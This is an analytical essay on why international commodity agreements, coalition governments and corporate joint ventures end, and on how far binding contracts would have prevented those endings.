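The first of six International Tin Agreements took effect in 1956. *Conduct Unbecoming* (Mallory, 1990) describes how the system worked and how it failed. Its members were tin-producing countries, such as Malaysia, and tin-consuming countries, such as Britain. Each group had 1,000 votes on the International Tin Council, which ran a buffer stock from London and could impose export quotas. Most major decisions needed two thirds of the votes in each group.

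The International Tin Council kept the price within its range about 70% of the time in its first 23 years. Its buffer stock ran out of money in 1958, but the Council survived because it had no bank debt. From 1965, the members let it borrow against its tin.

By the 1970s, the members disagreed about what the tin agreement was for. Producers whose mines were expensive to run, such as Bolivia, wanted it to raise their earnings, while many consuming countries wanted only a steadier price. Bolivia and the United States both stayed out of the sixth agreement, which began in 1982. Brazil, whose mines were the cheapest in the world to run, had never joined.

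The collapse took about four years:

1. In 1981, during a deep recession, the world used only 85% as much tin as it produced. The Council raised its price range anyway.
2. In 1982, it bought 51,665 tonnes, more than a quarter of what the world used in a normal year. It also imposed export controls, and its producing members cut their exports by almost 40% for three years.
3. Outsiders sold more at the high price. Brazil increased its exports by over 50% in 1984, to more than a tenth of the world total, and smugglers in Southeast Asia sold about the same amount.
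4. The Council set its price floor in Malaysian ringgits but did most of its borrowing in pounds. As the pound weakened, the floor rose from £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to over £10,000 in early 1985. The Council used up its cash and relied on loans and on contracts to buy tin later.
5. The pound recovered in the spring of 1985, which cut the value of the Council's tin in pounds but not its debts. Banks asked for more tin as security, and the Council could not provide it all.

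Canada recommended a lower floor price for tin, but Malaysia had enough votes to block one. In September, a group of producers agreed to plan a £60 million rescue. One country offered to pay early but never did. The banks froze the Council's credit, and on 24 October 1985 the buffer stock manager telephoned the London Metal Exchange to say he was out of funds. The Council had gross liabilities of £897 million. It or its creditors had to dispose of about 120,000 tonnes of tin, equal to eight months of world consumption.

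The creditors then proposed a new company to sell the tin slowly over three years. Most members conditionally supported the plan, but Indonesia and Thailand rejected it in March 1986. Indonesia objected that its £15 million share of the cost was out of proportion to what it would gain. The English courts held that the member governments did not owe the Council's debts.

Broken promises contributed to this collapse: smugglers evaded the export controls, and a producer failed to pay what it had offered. But the main problem was that the Council could not sustain its price while producers outside the agreement were free to expand. *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986) concludes that such agreements need realistic prices and control over a high proportion of production. In The Northern Miner's *The tin metal scheme that went wrong*, W. Keith Buck, a Canadian, likewise recalled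 that the floor price had been too high for too long and had encouraged too much production.

A version of the treaty that members could not break would have stopped smuggling from their countries, but it would not have bound Brazil, and Malaysia would have kept its veto over the floor price. If the world produces 100 tonnes a year at the target price and uses 85, somebody has to buy the other 15 every year to hold that price.

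A treaty that obliged governments to cover the Council's losses would have made more difference. SUNS (1987), a bulletin on trade and development, described how the tin agreement would have worked if tied to the Common Fund, a UN scheme for financing buffer stocks. Governments would have had to guarantee two thirds of the value of the Council's forward purchases and deposit the rest in cash. The creditors could then have recovered more of their money. Governments facing such a bill might have insisted on a lower floor price years earlier, or refused to join. Several European governments refused to pay even after the collapse.

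### The coffee agreement

Coffee exporters had an unusual advantage because the countries that bought their coffee helped enforce the quotas. According to a Senate Finance Committee report on an American bill, each shipment from a member country carried a certificate of origin, which helped the International Coffee Organization (ICO) detect exporters that sold too much. The bill let the president ban imports from members that lacked a certificate and, in some circumstances, limit imports from non-members. An exporter that cheated therefore risked having its largest customers turn its coffee away.

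According to the economist Jay Coggins, the coffee market was more or less orderly under this system from 1963 to 1989, while the agreements for cocoa, sugar, rubber and tin had modest success at best.

The members had also agreed on when to stop limiting exports. The Los Angeles Times article *ICO Moves to Halt Soaring Prices* (1986) reports that a rule required the ICO to suspend all quotas if the price of coffee stayed above $1.5008 a pound for 45 days. In February 1986, coffee cost about $1.80 a pound, and the ICO suspended the quotas. They returned the following year.

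Two disputes ended the coffee export quotas for good. The first was over how the global quota was divided among exporters. *International Coffee Agreement 1983* (FCDO, 1986) lists each exporter's share in an annex. Drinkers were coming to prefer milder, better coffee, but the shares still reflected older demand, so importers could not get as much mild coffee as they wanted. Brazil, the largest exporter, refused to accept a smaller quota.

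The second dispute was over sales to non-members, which the quotas did not limit. Suppose an exporter has 100 bags and a quota of 70. It sells 70 to member countries for $120 each and the other 30 elsewhere for $60. This breaks no rule, but buyers in member countries pay twice as much as buyers elsewhere. The United States led the importers in demanding more high-quality coffee and an end to these cheap sales. The members could not agree on new quotas, and the ICO suspended the old ones in July 1989.

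Four years later, coffee prices were down by as much as 50%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Latin Americans Try to Raise Coffee Prices* (1993). Exporters probably lost far more from the breakdown than they would have by compromising. Suppose Brazil had been selling 30 bags at $120 each, and a compromise would have cut its quota to 27. With the compromise, it would have earned $3,240. At $60 a bag, it would have to sell 54 bags to earn as much. This comparison is rough, since Brazil also sold coffee outside the quota and part of the price fall may have had other causes.

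The exporters therefore disagreed about how to divide the gains from an agreement. The importers, however, gained from cheaper coffee, so it is unclear whether any new agreement would have left both groups better off than having none. In 1993, Brazil, Colombia and the Central American countries agreed to hold back 20% of their exports, this time without the importers.

The quotas ended without anyone having to break the treaty. The 1983 agreement was due to expire in September 1989, so making it unbreakable would have preserved the quotas for only a few more months. Making it permanent as well would have locked in shares that no longer matched demand. According to Global Coffee Report, the German coffee trader Bernhard Rothfos argued at the time that the agreement had failed because it could not adapt to changing market conditions. The members would have needed a rule for adjusting shares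 that no exporter could block, and Brazil had little reason to accept one.

### Cocoa, sugar and rubber

The cocoa agreement's buffer stock ran out of money in 1982, three years before tin's. The Multinational Monitor reported in 1986 that the buffer stock still had a large surplus of cocoa. The Ivory Coast, the largest producer, had stayed out of the agreement signed in 1980. The same article described the sugar agreement as falling apart. The European Community had stayed out of it while exporting large amounts of subsidised sugar.

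The World Bank's *The rise and collapse of international supply management* dates the end of the sugar agreement to the late 1980s and the end of the last cocoa agreement to 1993. The rubber agreement collapsed after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, when Malaysia and Thailand, two of the largest producers, withdrew.

### How OPEC survives broken quotas

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has outlived all of these agreements, although its members routinely break their promises. It adopted formal production quotas in 1982. In a summary of his research for Good Authority, the political scientist Jeff Colgan reported that members had produced more than their quotas 96% of the time. Countries that joined OPEC did not slow their production, and output did not usually change after quotas did. Colgan concluded in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that OPEC has little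 or no effect on how much its members produce.

Michael Levi, an energy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that Colgan's tests would miss some effects. A country that expects to sell less oil may, for example, do less to attract investment in new wells. Levi also pointed out that failing to find a statistically significant effect does not show that there is none. In a response that Levi published in *Does OPEC Matter?*, Colgan said he was claiming that there is no good evidence that OPEC is a cartel.

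Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2017), in *Market Power, Production (Mis)Allocation and OPEC*, found evidence that OPEC restrained production. They used data on oil production from 1970 to 2014 to estimate the extra cost of pumping expensive oil while cheaper oil stayed in the ground, and attributed between $105 billion and $163 billion of that cost to OPEC's market power.

Both findings could be right. Suppose a country could pump 4.85 million barrels a day, has a quota of 3.4 million and pumps 3.6 million. It has broken its promise, but it is still holding back 1.25 million barrels a day.

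Colgan called the idea of OPEC as a cartel a "rational myth" and argued that members stay because it brings them political benefits. The Cato Institute (2023) similarly described OPEC as more a political club than an effective cartel. Semafor's *The UAE's OPEC exit is no surprise* (2026) gives a more economic explanation, that the large producers run the organisation and need it when prices crash, as in 2020, when it cut output by nearly 10 million barrels a day within weeks. Saudi Arabia has repeatedly made the largest cuts to compensate for members such as Iraq and Kazakhstan that exceed their quotas. Those members have little reason to leave, because they benefit from the Saudi cuts and face only mild consequences for cheating.

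Members that overproduced in 2026 faced mild consequences. OPEC+, which adds Russia and other exporters to OPEC, asks them to compensate by producing less later. Gnana (2026) reported in *Four Opec+ producers plan to triple compensation cuts by June* that Kazakhstan had promised to make up 669,000 barrels a day by June. That was about 43% of its March quota, which Rigzone's *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans from 4 Countries* (2026) gives as 1.569 million. In June, OPEC+ extended the deadline for making up overproduction to the end of December, according to Anton Kazakov (2026) of the Russian broadcaster Vesti.

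The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had also promised to make up for past overproduction, but it left OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026. According to The National's *No more quotas* (2026), it had raised its capacity by nearly 40% in six years, to 4.85 million barrels a day, while its quota was 3.4 million. The war with Iran affected the timing, because the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had already taken so much oil off the market that the announcement hardly moved prices.

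In September, the UAE produced 470,000 barrels a day more than its quota would have allowed, according to the OPEC figures in MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026). The UAE's state oil company disputes the data.

The UAE left over how quotas were divided. In 2021, it had refused to extend a production cut because OPEC+ based its share on its 2018 output, which predated much of its investment. That refusal is unusually direct evidence of the terms it would have rejected. If quotas had been unbreakable and permanent, the UAE would probably have invested less or left sooner. Angola also left after a quota dispute, in 2024.

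These disputes are harder to settle because each country has private information about its own capacity, and a country that wants a larger quota has reason to overstate it. The UAE had disputed OPEC's assessment of its capacity. Waters reports in *OPEC+ delays decision on production quotas* that OPEC+ has since postponed its review of members' capacity and its decision on future quotas until June 2027.

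The overproduction that Colgan counted was a commitment problem if members would have agreed to the same quotas knowing they could not exceed them, but some probably would not have. Kazakhstan or Iraq, for example, may accept a low quota because they lose little by ignoring it.

### How much an unbreakable treaty would have changed

| Agreement | Broken promises | Disagreement on terms | Growth of outside supply | Untenable price | Would an unbreakable treaty have saved it? |
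|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tin | Minor | Important | Important | Main cause | Probably not |
| Coffee | Minor | Main cause | Minor | Minor | Possibly |
| Cocoa | Minor | Unclear | Important | Important | Probably not |
| Sugar | Unclear | Unclear | Important | Unclear | Probably not |
| Rubber | Minor | Important | Minor | Unclear | Possibly |
| OPEC | Frequent | Important | Important | – | Still operating |

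These classifications are judgements, and those for cocoa, sugar and rubber rest on much thinner evidence than those for tin and coffee. Conflict of interest was the main cause of the coffee breakdown and kept the tin members from lowering their floor price. External causes, such as outside producers, recession and the Asian crisis, mattered more in the other cases. Private information mattered in tin as well as oil, because the International Tin Council withheld current details of its trading even from its own members. Commitment problems are most visible in OPEC, which still exists.

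Binding contracts would have prevented between zero and two of the five endings (0% to 40%). The low estimate is zero because no agreement collapsed mainly over a member's broken promise. The high estimate counts coffee and rubber. It assumes that coffee exporters would have signed a binding rule for changing their shares and that rubber producers would have given up the right to leave. Both assumptions are doubtful, so the true share is probably closer to the low estimate. Five cases are too few for a precise estimate.

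## Why multiparty governments end early

In most parliamentary democracies no party wins a majority of seats, so several parties have to govern together. These coalitions are easier to study than cartels or wartime alliances because nearly all have known start and end dates, and the partners usually publish what they promised each other, although no court enforces those promises.

### How researchers classify the endings

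Political scientists call a government's ending technical if it happens only because the term is over or the prime minister has died. They call all other endings discretionary, meaning that somebody chose them. Researchers ask experts on each country what caused these discretionary endings. The partners may have clashed over policy, quarrelled over people or appointments, lost a vote in parliament or called an early election, or one of the parties may have split internally.

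Bergman, Ilonszki and Hellström collected such judgements for governments that ended between 2008 and 2021 in ten countries of Central and Eastern Europe. Their percentages imply 87 endings, of which 53 were discretionary.

| How the government ended | Number | Share of all endings |
|---|---|---|
| Regular election | 30 | 34.5% |
| Policy conflict between partners | 16 | 18.4% |
| Defeat by the opposition in parliament | 12 | 13.8% |
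| Early election | 8 | 9.2% |
| Personal conflict between partners | 7 | 8.0% |
| Conflict within a party | 5 | 5.7% |
| Voluntary addition of a partner | 1 | 1.1% |

Conflicts between partners, over policy or people, account for 23 of the 53 discretionary endings, or about 43%. The causes add up to only 49, apparently because the experts gave some governments two causes and others none.

According to Bergman and his colleagues, Western European governments end for much the same reasons, except that about a quarter end with an early election. Moury and Timmermans (*Inter-Party Conflict Management in Coalition Governments*, 2013) likewise describe policy conflict as the second most common cause of endings in Western Europe, after regular elections.

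These figures overstate how often coalitions fail. If a prime minister resigns and the same parties carry on under a successor, the government counts as having ended early, even though the coalition has survived.

The labels given to coalition breakups also don't show whether a contract would have helped. In 1994, the Irish prime minister, Albert Reynolds of Fianna Fáil, appointed his attorney general to head the High Court at a cabinet meeting that Labour Party ministers did not attend. The public was angry about the delayed extradition of a priest accused of child abuse, and many blamed the attorney general. Labour left and formed a government with two other parties. *Serious Conflicts with Benign Outcomes* (So 2023) classes this as a conflict that was not about policy. But if Labour could have held Reynolds to a promise to agree on senior appointments with it, the coalition might have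 lasted.

### When leaving pays

*Coalition Termination and the Strategic Timing of Parliamentary Elections* (Lupia and Strøm, 1995) models how parties decide whether to bring down a government. In the model, an event such as a scandal changes what each party can expect from a new election or from different partners. A party whose votes the government needs will leave if either option is worth more to it than the best terms its present partners will offer.

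Suppose parties A and B have a year left in office. The year is worth 10 in total, of which A gets 7 and B gets 3. B then rises in the polls, and an immediate election would be worth 5 to B and 4 to A after the cost of campaigning. B now prefers an election to its share, but A can offer B 5.5 and keep 4.5, which both prefer to an election. If an election were worth 7 to B, however, the coalition would need at least 11 to satisfy both parties. It would have only 10, so the government would fall.

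Lupia and Strøm therefore concluded that shocks need not bring down a government, and that a party expecting to do well in an election will not always force one. Staying in government also becomes less valuable as the next regular election approaches, because less time in office remains. In data from 15 countries, early elections become more likely later in the term, which broadly fits this part of the argument.

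A binding contract could matter in the case where A offers B 5.5, because without one A may take back the extra share once B's good polls fade. If B expects this, it may force an election now, like the country in Powell's model that attacks before its rival grows stronger. In the case where an election is worth 11 to the two parties together, they would agree to cancel the contract.

Smaller partners may have a good reason to leave. Governing parties in coalitions lose an average of about 2.5 percentage points at the next election, according to an earlier estimate that So cites. In So's study of 591 governing parties in 15 Western European countries between 1950 and 2019, smaller partners that shared responsibility for a breakup over policy gained about 3.6 points, while the prime minister's party neither gained nor lost. When the prime minister's party was responsible for a breakup over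 a scandal, personal quarrel or similar cause, it lost 5.8 points, although this figure rests on far fewer cases.

So's explanation is that voters dislike compromise and find it hard to tell a small party's views from those of the prime minister's party. Leaving over policy makes the difference clear. But parties choose when to leave, and those that expect to gain votes are more likely to leave, so the average small party might gain less than 3.6 points by leaving.

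Leaving a coalition may also hurt a party later. Margit Tavits found that former partners tend to shun parties that withdrew (cited in Müller, Bäck and Hellström 2023, *Coalition dynamics*).

Constitutional rules affect the choice too. *Party System Polarization* reports that wide differences between the parties in parliament by themselves have little effect on a government's survival. When they do threaten it, the danger is often reduced by rules such as the constructive vote of no confidence, which lets parliament remove a prime minister only by electing a successor. Improta studied 429 governments in 20 Western European countries and found that those facing greater political constraints were more likely to end early. A party that cannot change policy in office has less reason to stay in government.

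### Do written agreements keep governments together?

A coalition agreement lists policies that the partners endorse before they take office. Some scholars dismissed these agreements as being for show, because ministers could ignore them.

Moury and Timmermans tested this by following 114 major conflicts between partners in 11 governments in Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. About a third of the policy deals in the coalition agreements were precise. When partners fought over something a deal covered, they almost always fell back on the deal. In earlier work on eight governments in the same countries, Moury found that cabinets adopted on average 68% of the promises a researcher could check.

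This is a high rate for promises without legal force. Party leaders can enforce them by refusing to reappoint a disloyal minister, blocking the minister's proposals in cabinet, or having their members of parliament draft the law instead.

Researchers disagree about whether agreements also make governments last longer. In *Stability Through Control*, Krauss asked whether comprehensive agreements lower the risk of an early end. Her published article found that coalition agreements make governments more stable, according to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *New article by Svenja Krauss published by West European Politics*. Erik Damgaard's 2008 study of Western Europe, which Müller and colleagues summarise, found that written agreements mattered little, but that a strong mutual commitment to coalition discipline, meaning that the partners vote together, helped governments avoid ending in conflict.

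Researchers disagree about whether coalition agreements make governments last longer or end sooner, so nobody can say with confidence how many months an agreement adds. Moury found that parties write longer agreements when they distrust each other, so the coalitions most likely to fail may have the most detailed agreements, which would hide a real benefit. On the other hand, parties that already agree on most things may find it easier to write a detailed programme, and their governments would last longer anyway.

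Agreements may do more for a government's output than for its survival. Müller and colleagues describe research on 11 Western European countries from 1978 to 2017, which found that governments with written agreements passed more economic reforms. The effect was clearest in coalitions with no more parties than they needed for a majority.

An agreement can even make a breakup more likely. When three Norwegian parties formed a government in 1989, the Conservatives favoured European integration and the Centre Party opposed it. The coalition agreement included what Norwegians call a suicide paragraph, which provided that the coalition would dissolve if a certain kind of unresolved disagreement became important. The parties could instead have promised to stay together over Europe. A year later, talks on the European Economic Area made the issue urgent, and the Centre Party left. It gained about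 10 percentage points at the next election.

### How partners watch each other

A minister knows more about her department than her coalition partners do, and she can delay or weaken a policy she dislikes. Parties therefore monitor each other's ministers. When one party runs the finance ministry, another may appoint the deputy, known as a junior minister. Parties also question a partner's ministers in parliament and chair the parliamentary committees that examine its bills. They settle disputes in a committee of party leaders.

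Michael Laver and Kenneth Shepsle proposed a simpler solution in which each party decides policy in the ministries it controls. If the Greens get the environment ministry, they do not have to trust another party's promise about rivers. *Cabinet Formation and Coalition Governance* (Klüver and Krauss, 2022), which examines 218 governments in 24 countries, similarly argues that parties have less reason to negotiate a detailed agreement when they get the ministries they want.

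These arrangements, like the sales figures that cartel members exchanged, show that partners worry about cheating. The arrangements may also explain why experts seldom record a broken promise as the cause of a government's early end.

### Germany, 2021–24

The Social Democrats, the Greens and the Free Democrats (FDP) signed a 177-page agreement on 7 December 2021. The Social Democrats and Greens wanted more public investment. The FDP wanted no tax increases and a return to the debt brake, a constitutional limit on borrowing. The three parties reconciled these aims partly by moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund.

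Russia invaded Ukraine less than three months later, which raised the cost of energy and defence. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court struck down the €60 billion transfer, so the parties had to find other money or drop some of their plans.

By the autumn of 2024 Germany's coalition parties could not agree on the next budget. Christian Lindner, the finance minister and FDP leader, circulated a paper calling for tax cuts and a weaker climate policy. On 6 November Chancellor Olaf Scholz asked him to suspend the debt brake, partly to pay for aid to Ukraine. Lindner refused, and Scholz dismissed him. The FDP left the government, Scholz lost a confidence vote on 16 December, and Germans voted in February 2025, seven months early.

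Newspapers then reported that FDP leaders had been planning their exit for weeks. The party published an internal paper with a timetable for leaving, and its general secretary resigned. The FDP had therefore bargained over the budget while hiding how ready it was to leave. The gamble failed when the party's vote share fell from 11.4% to 4.3% at the next election and it lost all its seats.

An enforceable coalition agreement would have helped Lindner, because it included the debt brake, but it would not have supplied the missing €60 billion. A ban on leaving could have kept the FDP in office until September 2025, but the partners would still have had no budget they could all accept.

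The Social Democrats and Greens probably would not have signed an agreement to give up the emergency exception to the debt brake, which the constitution allows and the coalition used. The FDP probably would not have promised to vote for any budget its larger partners proposed. The coalition ended mainly because the parties' interests conflicted, which borrowing had hidden until the court's ruling.

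### The Netherlands, 2024–25

Geert Wilders withdrew his support from a Dutch government in 2012, and the largest mainstream party, the liberal VVD, then refused to govern with him for more than a decade. His anti-immigration Party for Freedom (PVV) won 37 of the 150 seats in the lower house in November 2023, and by 2024 the shunning that Tavits described had ended.

In May 2024 the PVV, the VVD, the centrist New Social Contract and a farmers' party reached an outline agreement, promising the strictest asylum policy in Dutch history. The other three parties would not accept Wilders as prime minister, so the coalition chose Dick Schoof, a civil servant who belonged to none of the four. His cabinet took office in July, with a PVV minister in charge of asylum.

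On 26 May 2025, Wilders presented ten further demands, including soldiers to guard the border and a halt to all asylum applications. He wanted the other leaders to sign them. They answered that his own minister could make proposals, and on 3 June he withdrew his party from the government. Schoof resigned the same day, after eleven months in office.

Wilders complained that his partners were not delivering on asylum, but the evidence that they had broken their word is weak. The main asylum bills were already before parliament, and the lower house passed them a month after he left the coalition. He wanted better terms than he had accepted a year earlier. His party, the PVV, fell to 26 seats at the October election.

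In this case a binding contract could have worked. The other parties were willing to continue on the agreed terms, so a binding promise by Wilders not to leave over new demands would have kept the cabinet in office longer. He probably would not have made one, because threatening to bring down the government was his best way to get those demands met. His partners also wanted to keep their distance. New Social Contract had walked out of the talks once, and all four parties settled for an outline agreement and a prime minister from outside their ranks.

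### How many early endings a contract would have prevented

Conflicting interests are the most common recorded cause, mainly policy disputes between partners. External causes, such as court rulings, wars and scandals, often start these disputes but seldom end a government without them. Private information contributes when a party hides that it is ready to leave, as the FDP did. Commitment problems are hard to find in the records, partly because the experts' categories do not include broken promises.

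Binding contracts would have prevented between 0% and about 43% of the 53 early endings in Central and Eastern Europe. The low end is zero because no ending was recorded as a broken promise. The high end assumes that contracts would have prevented all 23 endings attributed to conflicts between partners over policy or people. It leaves out the 12 defeats in parliament, although some of those may have depended on deserters from the governing parties.

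The true share is probably below 20%. Partners already keep most of their written promises, and the disputes that end governments tend to concern matters they left open. The German and Dutch parties would probably have refused a contract that settled those matters, and the Norwegian parties had already written an exit into their agreement.

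## Why joint ventures and alliances between firms end

Firms can usually sue a partner that breaks a contract, unless the contract is something like a price-fixing deal, whereas political parties cannot sue each other over a broken coalition agreement. A strategic alliance is an agreement between firms to carry out a project or run part of a business together. In a joint venture, the partners also set up a separate company that they jointly own. Because courts can usually enforce these agreements, their failures can show which problems remain even when promises are enforceable.

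### Where the failure rates come from

Management writers often claim that between 30% and 70% of alliances fail. *Simple Rules for Making Alliances Work* (Hughes and Weiss, 2007) puts the rate at 60% to 70%. *Managing Partner Relations in Joint Ventures*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, repeats an estimate of 50% to 60% for joint ventures but warns that failure is not clearly defined.

The claim that joint ventures often fail goes back partly to estimates by Michael Porter and Kathryn Harrigan in the late 1980s that half or more of them end. Later writers generally treated a high rate of endings as a high rate of failure. *Rigor and Relevance of IJV Exit Research*, a review of studies of international joint ventures, points out that researchers often counted a venture as a failure if it had disappeared from their data. In *International Joint Venture Instability*, Yan and Zeng (1999) likewise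 complained that earlier studies had not explained how a venture's instability related to its performance.

Suppose researchers follow 100 joint ventures for ten years and ask both parent companies of each whether they are satisfied. Both parents are satisfied in 50 ventures, only one in 20, and neither in 30. By the tenth year 70 ventures have ended, including at least 20 whose parents were both satisfied. The failure rate is 30% if failure means that both parents are dissatisfied, 50% if it means that at least one is, and 70% if it means that the venture ended. The first two figures depend on managers' opinions, and the third counts some ventures as failures even though they did what their owners wanted.

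Hennart, Kim and Zeng (1998), in *The impact of joint venture status on the longevity of Japanese stakes*, raised another problem with the finding that one third to two thirds of international joint ventures break up. Companies also close or sell subsidiaries they own outright. If 50% of joint ventures and 35% of wholly owned subsidiaries end within ten years, having a partner explains only about 15 of the 50 percentage points. Joint ventures may also end sooner because their contracts often make leaving easy by letting one partner buy out the other.

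### Planned and unplanned endings

Makino, Chan and colleagues (2007), in *Intended and unintended termination of international joint ventures*, separated ventures that ended because they had achieved their purpose from those that ended because of something unexpected. About 10% of the endings were intended and 90% unintended, though the proportions varied a good deal with the partners' purpose in forming the venture. The article's catalogue record lists its subject as Japan from 1996 to 2001, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

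The 90% figure covers all unintended endings, not only those caused by mistrust. Makino and colleagues counted an ending as unintended if an unexpected event caused it, whether that event arose outside the venture, inside it or between the partners. A car factory might close because the host government changed its tariffs, because the factory could not control its costs, or because its owners fell out. All three endings would count as unintended, but a more reliable promise between the owners would probably matter only in the last case.

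An unintended ending may also be good for both partners. Suppose two firms each own half of a venture worth 120 to the first and 80 to the second. The second firm values its half at 40 and the first values that half at 60, so both gain if the first buys it for 50. The coalition ends because one partner has a better use for the business.

Bruce Kogut, a management scholar, studied 92 manufacturing joint ventures in the United States. In *Why Joint Ventures Die So Quickly*, published in Chief Executive, he reported that one partner was more likely to buy the venture if the venture's industry had few competitors or grew unexpectedly. His example was a power-generation venture between Asea Brown Boveri (ABB) and Westinghouse, whose contract gave ABB the right to buy the venture and Westinghouse the right to sell it. If either firm used its right, the venture would end as the contract allowed,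 but a researcher who treated every ending as a failure would record it as one.

Joint ventures seem to be closed and sold for different reasons. In *The Termination of International Joint Ventures*, Mata and Portugal found that a venture's size, and whether its assets were tailored to it, affected the chance of closure but not the chance that one partner would buy the other out. Buyouts depended partly on how the partners initially divided the shares.

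### Rivalry and opportunism

Kogut (1989), in *The Stability of Joint Ventures*, examined how long-term relationships between partners compete with industry conditions that encourage them to become rivals. In his data, partners were less likely to dissolve a venture if they had other business agreements with each other. He compared this to nuclear deterrence, because each side has something to lose.

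Park and Russo (1996), in *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation*, studied joint ventures in the electronics industry. They counted a venture as failed if the partners dissolved it or sold it to an outsider, but not if one partner bought it. Ventures were significantly less likely to survive if the partners competed with each other outside the venture. The failure rate rose until the middle of a venture's life and then declined. One possible reason is that partners need time to find out whether they suit each other, and the pairs that stay together after that tend to be well matched.

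In *The effect of national culture, organizational complementarity, and economic motivation*, Park and Ungson (1997) compared several explanations for why joint ventures dissolve, using data on 186 ventures. Rivalry and the threat of opportunism (one partner exploiting the other) predicted dissolution better than organisational differences between the partners did. Cultural distance had no general effect, and ventures between American and Japanese firms lasted longer than those between two American firms. These results count against the idea that joint ventures fail mainly because partners from different countries misunderstand each other.

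These results suggest that commitment problems persist even where firms can go to court, but rivalry is also a conflict of interest. Two electronics firms that develop a chip together may both want to sell it to the same customer. Each may also fear that the other will use what it learns to build a better chip alone. A contract that kept the knowledge inside the venture would remove the second problem but not the first. Either problem could explain Park and Russo's finding.

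A firm that distrusts its partner can sometimes buy the partner out instead of closing the venture. Konara, Stone and Mohr, in *Explaining alternative termination modes of international joint ventures*, argue that a firm is more likely to buy a venture, and less likely to sell its stake, when its partner becomes riskier. Owning the whole venture removes the need to rely on the partner's promises, much as merging does in Wei Dai's comparison of trading and merging. If Konara and colleagues are right, some buyouts that look like business successes were responses to commitment problems.

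### What no contract can specify

Courts can enforce only what a contract covers, and no contract covers every future event. Economists call such contracts incomplete.

Suppose a carmaker wants a new kind of brake that is worth 100 to it. To make the brakes, a supplier has to spend 60 on a machine with no other use. The contract sets a price of 70, so the supplier would gain 10 and the carmaker 30. After the supplier buys the machine, a new safety rule requires a different brake, which the machine can make but the contract does not mention. A court would enforce the price of 70 only for the old brakes, which the carmaker no longer wants, so the two firms have to bargain again. If they split the 100 evenly, the supplier gets 50 and loses 10 overall.

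If q is the chance of such a change, the supplier can expect to gain

70(1 − q) + 50q − 60 = 10 − 20q

If q is greater than one half, it will therefore refuse to build the machine, and the firms will lose a joint gain of 40 even though both would have kept every promise in the contract.

The carmaker and the supplier could agree on a price of 70 for any brake the carmaker might need, but the supplier could then deliver the cheapest brake that met the rules. They could instead promise to accept an arbitrator's price for anything new. This works better, as long as the arbitrator can judge what a new brake is worth and neither firm can ignore the ruling. So a binding contract can partly make up for missing terms by setting out how the firms will settle them.

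Ownership offers another solution. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that ownership matters because an asset's owner decides how to use it in situations the contract doesn't cover. If the carmaker owned the machine, the supplier would not have to risk 60 on it. In a joint venture both partners invest, so each could lose money if the project goes badly. But they also share the right to decide how to use the assets, and they may disagree.

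Shared ownership also lets a partner take more than its share in less visible ways. Suppose two firms each own half of a venture that makes a profit of 10, and one of them sells it parts. If that firm charges 4 more in total for the parts, the venture's profit falls to 6. The seller now gets 4 + 3 = 7 and its partner gets 3, although each still owns half. Kogut warned against this and advised partners to take their profits mainly as dividends, so that both would care about the venture's own profit.

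A contract can fix the price of parts, but effort is harder to specify. A firm that promises ten engineers can send ten mediocre ones, and its partner may never be able to prove it. According to Kogut, clauses about developing new technology are especially hard to write and enforce. For example, a supplier may offer a low price and later claim that development cost more than it expected.

Firms sometimes avoid the problem by sharing less. General Motors and Toyota agreed not to share a brand or create a common one for their venture's cars, so neither had to trust the other with its reputation. Kogut advised firms to assume that any technology they brought to a venture would leak, and either to sell it to the venture at a fair price or to keep it out. Sharing less makes a venture safer but may make it less worthwhile.

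### What detailed contracts do

In 2002, Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger surveyed managers whose firms bought information services from others to test whether partners with more detailed contracts cooperate less, as they might if contracts were a sign of distrust. They found that contracts and trust reinforced each other. Firms with more detailed contracts also had more cooperative relationships, and managers were more satisfied with exchanges that had both. However, firms may put more work into both the contract and the relationship when they already expect a deal to go well.

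The kind of contract clause also matters. In a 2011 article, Deepak Malhotra and Fabrice Lumineau studied whether firms in legal disputes were willing to keep working together. They distinguished clauses that control a partner, such as bans and penalties, from clauses that coordinate the work, such as those setting out who does what and when. Control clauses were associated with less trust in the partner's goodwill and, overall, less willingness to continue. Coordination clauses were associated with more confidence in the partner's competence and more willingness to continue.

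A penalty clause may therefore deter cheating but make it harder to repair a relationship after a dispute. The causation could also run the other way, since firms that distrust each other from the start probably ask for more penalties. The study leaves out partners whose contracts worked so well that they never had a dispute.

### Managers' accounts of what went wrong

Much of what we know about why alliances fail comes from the people who ran them. Analysts quoted in MBA Depot's *Dispelling the Myths of Alliances* studied nearly 2,000 alliances and interviewed executives, who gave hundreds of explanations for failure, including breakdowns in trust and changes in strategy.

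Those two explanations may describe the same event. If a firm moves its best engineers to another project because its strategy has changed, its own managers will probably blame the strategy, while its partner's managers will more likely say the firm broke its word. A survey that reaches only one of the firms will miss the other's explanation.

People also tend to blame others for their failures, so managers' reports probably overstate how often partners cheat. In the 1980s there was heated debate over whether Japanese partners had robbed American firms of their technology. Kogut suggested that some of these firms, such as Honeywell in computers and Firestone in tyres, may no longer have been willing to stay in the business alone. If so, a fair test was to compare what they earned from the venture with what they would have earned by selling the business.

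Managers' expectations are another source of error. A manager who wants approval for a joint venture may promise too much, especially if someone else will run it. The president of one venture told Kogut that the first thing to do in the job was to tear up the business plan. A venture judged against such a plan may look like a failure even if both partners gained from it.

Case studies that follow both partners over time are less prone to these errors. *Learning from Failure* traces one failed international joint venture event by event and describes how outside shocks changed the partners' views of its efficiency and fairness. An outside event can thus end a venture by making terms that once seemed fair look unfair, even though nobody has broken them.

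### How many endings a stronger contract would have prevented

Unintended endings appear to come mostly from external causes and conflicts of interest, such as changing markets, new strategies at the parent firms, and competition between the partners elsewhere. Commitment problems remain where a court cannot observe a breach or the contract does not cover the case. Private information also contributes, because each partner knows more about its own effort and plans than the other does. Ventures that achieved their purpose, or that one partner bought at a price both were happy with, should not count as failures.

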